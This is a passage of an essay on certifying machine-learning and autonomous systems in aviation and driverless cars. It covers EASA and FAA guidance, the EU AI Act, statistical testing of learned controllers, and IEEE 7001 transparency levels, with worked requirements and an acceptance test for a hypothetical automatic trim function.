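- Level 0 systems gather or analyse information without interacting directly with users or feeding into decisions.
- Level 1 systems assist a person's analysis or decisions.
- Level 2 systems decide or act automatically while people oversee them.
- Level 3 systems operate with little or no human intervention at the time.

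The levels are a better guide to a system's authority than to the harm it could cause. A Level 1 system that suggests a radio frequency can do little harm, but one that helps a pilot find the runway in cloud could cause a crash. EASA therefore wants the amount of evidence to depend on both the safety risk and how much people rely on the system.

EASA's 2024 guidance on machine learning separates explanations by audience. Its chapter on human factors covers "operational explainability", for people using the system at work, and its chapter on assurance covers "development and post-ops explainability", for engineers and investigators. For example, a highlighted camera image could help an engineer find a fault in the training data but be useless to a pilot on final approach. An investigator needs the recorded inputs and the exact version of the weights to rerun the network and try counterfactuals.

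The proposal has not yet led to binding rules, as far as EASA's account shows. The agency published a third version of its guidance, also as a proposal, on 3 June 2026. Its paper for the September 2026 conference lists that document and NPA 2025-07 among the agency's recent work, but not a final decision or the second proposal.

### The FAA, the joint standard and the EU AI Act

The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) sets out a plan for developing methods and adds no new requirements. Its main distinction is between learned systems, which stay fixed after training, and learning systems, which keep changing in service. A fixed network gives the same output for the same input, so engineers can at least test the version that will fly. The FAA intends to proceed step by step, starting with lower-risk uses. The roadmap also warns against describing AI as if it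 were a person, because the people who design and operate it must remain responsible.

Both agencies expect to draw on a standard that SAE and EUROCAE, which both write technical standards for aviation, are developing together. SAE calls it ARP6983 and EUROCAE calls it ED-324. It would set out the steps that developers of machine learning must follow and document, roughly as DO-178C does for conventional software. Instead of tracing every behaviour to a line of code, developers would have to show where training data came from and whether it covers the intended conditions. The two bodies were still writing the standard when EASA published its 2024 guidance. Such a standard can make a network's development traceable without explaining its individual decisions.

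The EU AI Act affects aircraft and cars indirectly. Chapter III, Section 2 sets requirements for high-risk AI, including record-keeping, human oversight and enough transparency for users to interpret the output. Article 108 changes the EU's basic aviation law so that the Commission must take these requirements into account when it writes aviation rules about AI safety components, and EASA responded with NPA 2025-07. Articles 107 and 109 make the same change to the laws on approving motor vehicles. The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions, such as those on credit or jobs, but a driver cannot use it to find out why a car braked.

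### Well tested but unexplained

Whether a regulator can accept a learned controller on test results alone depends mostly on how much harm it could do. If a system runs for *n* hours without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n* per hour, assuming the tests resemble real use. Aviation rules limit failures classed as major to one in 100,000 hours, so engineers need 300,000 hours of testing, which a hundred aircraft flying 3,000 hours a year could provide in one year. The limit for catastrophic failures is one in a billion hours, so they need three billion hours, which would take a thousand aircraft a thousand years. Simulation can supply more hours, but it covers only the situations its designers thought to include. Strictly, engineers must also restart the count whenever they retrain the network.

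A regulator could therefore reasonably approve an unexplained system whose worst failure is classed as major or minor. London's argument works well for such systems because testing can provide the evidence he relies on.

A controller that could cause a catastrophe needs a separate system to limit it. Auto-GCAS limits human pilots, whose decisions it cannot explain either, by stepping in only at the last moment. A conventional system with rules that engineers can read could limit a learned controller in the same way. If the controller made a dangerous error once in 100,000 hours and the limiting system missed one in 10,000 of those errors, the combination would fail about once in a billion hours. That rate holds only if the two fail independently, so the limiting system needs its own sensors. Such a system is easier to build for terrain, which stays in place and appears on maps, than for pedestrians.

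With such a limit in place, the regulator does not need to know why the controller chose each action. It should still require recordings that let investigators rerun the same version of the controller with changed inputs, so they can find the cause of the remaining failures. Written reasons should not count towards approval unless the developer has shown that editing them changes the vehicle's actions to match. A developer that shows this must also show that the limiting system still works when the reasons are false.

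## Turning a demand for transparency into a testable requirement

"The system shall explain its actions" is too vague to test as a requirement in an aircraft specification. Suppose it applies to a hypothetical automatic pitch-trim function, which moves the horizontal stabilizer to push the nose down when the angle of attack gets too high. One manufacturer describes the function deep in a manual, another displays a message in the cockpit, and a third stores a reason for mechanics to download after landing. All three could claim to comply, and an inspector would have no grounds for rejecting any of them.

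The demand that autonomous systems explain their actions doesn't specify who should get the explanation, what it must contain or when it must arrive. It also doesn't define which actions count, which matters because an automatic trim system may make many small movements on an ordinary flight. Existing rules are sometimes just as vague. Section 25.1302 requires predictable behaviour without a way to measure it, and section 25.1309 requires that crews be able to respond "in a timely manner" without giving a time limit in seconds.

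### The levels of IEEE 7001

*IEEE P7001* (Winfield, Booth and colleagues, 2021) describes an attempt to turn transparency into properties that an assessor can find present or absent. P7001 was the draft of a standard that the engineering body IEEE (2022) published as IEEE 7001-2021. The standard covers all kinds of autonomous systems, from vehicles to chatbots.

It sets separate levels for users, the general public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. *Mind The Gap* (Schor, Norval and colleagues, 2024) lists the levels for users, which it takes from a late draft that hardly changed before publication. The levels for investigators below come from the 2021 draft's short version for robots.

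| Level | What users must get | What investigators must get |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Little or nothing | Nothing |
| 1 | Accessible information on how the system works, such as a manual | A recording of the situation around the robot before and during an accident |
| 2 | Interactive training material, such as a simulation | A timed log of sensor inputs, user commands and movements |
| 3 | A brief explanation, on request, of what the system just did | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
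| 4 | A brief explanation, on request, of what it would do in a given situation | The reasons for those decisions, also in the log |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation | Tools for visualising the log |

An assessor checks the evidence for each level and decides whether the robot meets it. The investigators' levels build on each other, so a robot cannot reach level 4 without a standard log, but the users' levels are independent, so a designer may provide a simulation instead of a manual. The robot gets a separate score for each group. For example, Winfield and colleagues gave an imaginary robot teddy bear levels 1 and 2 for users, level 1 for the public and level 2 for the other groups.

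Under the draft, a system complies if it reaches level 1 for a single group. The manual entry alone would therefore make the trim function compliant. Winfield and colleagues call a bare claim of compliance misleading, so manufacturers should publish all the scores.

Even the full scores could overstate the trim function's transparency. With a manual and a standard log that includes reasons, it would reach level 1 for users and level 4 for investigators without showing the pilots anything in flight. Level 3 for users would add a way to ask "why did you just do that?", but a pilot struggling to hold the nose up is unlikely to ask. Level 5 comes closest to what pilots need, but its definition doesn't include a deadline.

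IEEE calls the 7001 standard an "umbrella" from which others could develop more specific standards, for instance for autonomous vehicles. IEEE does not claim that it tells designers how to build transparency into a product. Winfield and colleagues recommend choosing the levels for each product by assessing the harm it could do.

### Does a higher level make a system safer?

Little seems to have been published on applying IEEE 7001 to real machines. Winfield and colleagues applied it to two imaginary ones, the teddy bear and a hospital vacuum cleaner. *Ethical assessment of a hospital disinfection robot*, by McGinn, Scott and colleagues, used a different standard, BS 8611, which covers ethical risks. *Robot Accident Investigation* (2020) set out plans for three staged accidents with real robots, one of them an autonomous vehicle, in which volunteers would act as victims, witnesses and investigators.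 Such an exercise could show whether a log helps investigators more when it includes the reasons for the robot's actions.

Schor and colleagues tested the standard's levels for users by interviewing 22 people who build software products. They asked each person about one of the first three levels, applied to one of the standard's examples, either video moderation or credit scoring. Four found the level appropriate, 11 found it appropriate only under certain conditions, and seven did not. One software engineer could not say whether he would have met level 1, because "accessible information" depends on who the users are and what they need to know. This is a serious problem for a level meant to have a yes-or-no answer, although a standard for one type of aircraft could at least define its users.

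Computer security has a similar scale, the Common Criteria, with seven levels of evaluation. According to *How to Quantify the Security Level of Embedded Systems?* (2021), the highest level means a product has been tested more, but not necessarily that it is more secure. IEEE 7001 levels likewise record which features a system has. A level 5 explanation could still be wrong or distracting, and Winfield and colleagues themselves warn that explanations can make people over-confident.

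### A specification for the trim function

A requirement for one function can be much more precise than a general standard. The figures here are illustrative:

| Entry | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The function has moved the stabilizer by 0.1 units |
| Message | "AUTO TRIM NOSE DOWN, AOA 18", where 18 is the current angle-of-attack reading |
| Channel | Text on both pilots' main displays, and a voice saying "auto trim" |
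| Deadline | One second after the stabilizer starts to move |
| Pilot's means of stopping it | A button on each control wheel that turns the function off for the rest of the flight but leaves the pilots' electric trim working |
| If the message fails | The function stops, and a separately wired light shows AUTO TRIM OFF |
| Data recorded | Both vane readings, stabilizer position, pilot inputs, software version, and the time of every movement and message |

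Movement triggers the message, rather than a fault, because a fault warning would miss a conflict like the one at Nagoya. The 0.1-unit threshold excludes tiny corrections. If the function's movements exceeded this threshold on most flights, pilots would learn to ignore the message, as they do any frequent false alert, and the engineers would have to raise the threshold or redesign the function.

This function compares two angle-of-attack vanes, so it acts on a false reading only if both are wrong in the same way, as on the Lufthansa flight from Bilbao. The message gives the reading so that pilots can check it. A reading of 18 degrees should look wrong in a normal climb at a safe airspeed. But most airlines flying the 737 MAX had not bought an angle-of-attack indicator, so training might have to teach pilots what a normal reading is.

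Engineers can set the deadline by working backwards from the point where the crew would lose control. Suppose the function moves the stabilizer at 0.2 units a second, and pilots can hold the nose up with the column until the stabilizer is 2 units out of position. That gives them ten seconds:

- one second for the message to appear
- five seconds to work out what is happening
- three seconds to press the button
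- one second in reserve

At the rate MCAS used, about 0.27 units a second, the same 2 units would take 7.4 seconds, leaving crews 2.4 seconds to work out the cause. If they cannot work it out that quickly, slowing the motor may help more than rewriting the message, because at 0.1 units a second they would have 15 seconds.

The displays send the function a confirmation when the text appears, so the function can detect a failed message. If no confirmation arrives within a second of the first movement, the function stops, and by then it has moved the stabilizer by only 0.2 units. However, a display fault could then remove the function just when the aircraft is close to a stall, so the manufacturer would have to show that pilots can fly safely without it.

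*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) is a draft standard for the robot equivalent of a flight recorder, and it is a useful model for the recorder here. Data flows only from the robot to the recorder, so a recorder fault cannot change what the robot does. A robot that answered "why did you do that?" by reading its own recorder would break this rule, a conflict acknowledged in the draft. The trim function should therefore send its message directly to the displays and store a copy in the recorder. In the draft, new records overwrite the oldest when the memory is full, so an aircraft version would need enough space for a whole flight.

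### An acceptance test

The manufacturer now has something to test, namely whether pilots can identify the cause within six seconds of the first movement. The test could run as follows:

1. Choose 59 two-pilot crews at random from the airlines that will fly the aircraft. All have taken the normal training course, and none has heard about the test from another crew.
2. In a simulator, during a normal climb, feed the trim function a false reading of 18 degrees from both vanes.
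3. Six seconds after the stabilizer starts to move, freeze the simulator and blank the displays.
4. Ask both pilots to write down, separately, what moved the stabilizer, in which direction, and whether they believe the reading behind it.
5. Pass the crew if the pilot flying gets all three right. Accept the message only if all 59 crews pass.

The test needs 59 crews to reach 95% confidence. If only 95% of all such crews would identify the cause in time, the chance of 59 successes in a row would be 0.95⁵⁹, or about 0.048. A lower success rate would make that chance smaller. If all 59 crews succeed, the manufacturer can therefore claim with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such crews would identify the cause in time. With 58 crews the chance would be 0.051, just above the 0.05 limit.

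Even a message that works for 99% of crews would pass this test only about 55% of the time, since all 59 crews must succeed and 0.99⁵⁹ is about 0.55. Testing 93 crews and allowing one failure supports the same claim and raises the chance of passing to about 76%, but the manufacturer has to choose this plan before seeing any results.

Even if the system passed the test, up to one crew in 20 might be unable to identify the cause. If both vanes gave the same false reading once in 10 million flight hours, and every crew that misunderstood it crashed, there would be one crash in 200 million hours. That is five times the rate allowed for catastrophic failures. Showing that 99.9% of crews can identify the cause would require testing almost 3,000 of them, so the manufacturer would do better to limit how far the function can move the stabilizer.

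Two further trials are necessary. Freezing the simulator gives pilots time to think, so a second group of crews must press the button within nine seconds while the simulator keeps running. A third group should face a real approach to a stall, in which the right response is to leave the function on. Otherwise a message could pass even if it led pilots to switch the function off every time. With 59 crews in each group, the manufacturer would need 177 crews.

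### What the test leaves out

Surprise is hard to reproduce in a simulator, where pilots expect something to go wrong. *Predictive Flightcrew Human Error Analysis* (General Aviation Manufacturers Association, 2024) points out that crew errors may be too rare to appear in a test, and that deliberately provoking one can involve priming the pilots.

GAMA developed an alternative from its review of reports on the 737 MAX. A team goes through each task on paper and lists the mistakes a crew could make, such as misreading a display or acting too late. The team then asks how serious each mistake would be and what in the design would help the crew recover. This can uncover mistakes that 59 crews happen not to make, but it cannot establish how often they would occur. GAMA tells manufacturers to assume that no validated method can reliably predict that frequency.

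Fatigue is missing too, unless the manufacturer tests some crews at the end of a long night duty. GAMA's method assumes that crews have had their required rest, so it doesn't fill this gap. It also recommends assessing one crew error at a time, although mistakes in an emergency may happen together.

The test's most serious omission is the other alerts. The engineers feed the false reading only to the trim function, so the stick shaker does not activate and the airspeed readings agree. Boeing simplified its tests of unwanted MCAS activation in a similar way. The simple version is still useful, because a message that fails without other alerts will also fail with them. If the message passes, the manufacturer should repeat the test with new crews and everything that two faulty vanes would set off.

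### A driverless car that stops in traffic

If the machine is instead a driverless car that has stopped in a traffic lane, nearly every entry changes:

| Entry | Requirement for the car |
|---|---|
| Trigger | The car is stopping in a lane for something other than a queue or a signal |
| Message | To passengers: "Stopped. The car will not move until staff have checked it." |
| Channel | Voice and screen for passengers, hazard lights for other drivers, a data link for remote staff |
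| Deadline | Hazard lights before the car stops, an alert to staff within 5 seconds, the passengers' message within 15 |
| Person's means of stopping it | A control that keeps the car still, for passengers inside and emergency workers outside |
| If the message fails | The car stays still with its hazard lights on, and staff phone the passengers |
| Data recorded | As for the aircraft, with camera images, detected objects and staff instructions in place of the vanes, stabilizer and pilot inputs |

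The aircraft's message helps a pilot stop a movement, but the car has already stopped. The danger may be that it starts again, as the Cruise taxi did in San Francisco. The message above tells passengers what the car will do next rather than giving a reason, which could be as wrong as that taxi's. It also commits the company to keeping the car still until someone has looked at the cameras.

*Advancing Explainable Autonomous Vehicle Systems* (2024) suggests that in a car that can handle all traffic situations, transparency may serve trust and comfort more than safety. That fits the 15 seconds allowed for passengers, who don't have to drive. But a frightened passenger might step out into moving traffic, so on a fast road the message should also tell them to stay inside.

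The log should include the objects the car detected. The IEEE Standards Association's *How To Make Autonomous Systems More Transparent and Trustworthy* says that simple event recorders in driverless cars showed investigators what went wrong but not why.

### How compliance can be empty

A manufacturer can meet a transparency requirement without helping anyone, most easily by supplying a manual that nobody reads. Such a manual earns level 1 for users under IEEE 7001, even if no pilot can remember the trim function. Tests of crews who have had only the normal training would expose this problem.

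A message can also name a mode without stating its effect. "TRIM PROTECTION ACTIVE" would be accurate and could appear on time, but the crew would still have to work out what the aircraft was about to do, as with RETARD at Amsterdam. The acceptance test therefore checks whether the crew can say which way the stabilizer moved.

A true reason can also arrive too late. If the displays are busy, the function might send its message after half a second, but the pilots might see it only after eight seconds. A log that stored only the sending time would show that the manufacturer had met the deadline, so the recorder has to store the time the text appeared.

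The draft standard for robot recorders has a field for each decision and the reason for it, but the field is optional. A robot's recorder could therefore follow the draft and still give investigators no reasons for the robot's decisions.

Finally, a manufacturer can meet the requirement with an explanation that is true but unhelpful. The engineer who could not assess level 1 told Schor and colleagues to imagine a malicious programmer following the requirement to the letter. Such a programmer, with several true reasons for refusing a loan, could pick the most offensive one. For the trim function, an equally useless message would be "AUTO TRIM: IMPROVING HANDLING". It would be true, because engineers designed the function to improve handling, but it would still be displayed while the function pushed the nose down in response to a false reading.
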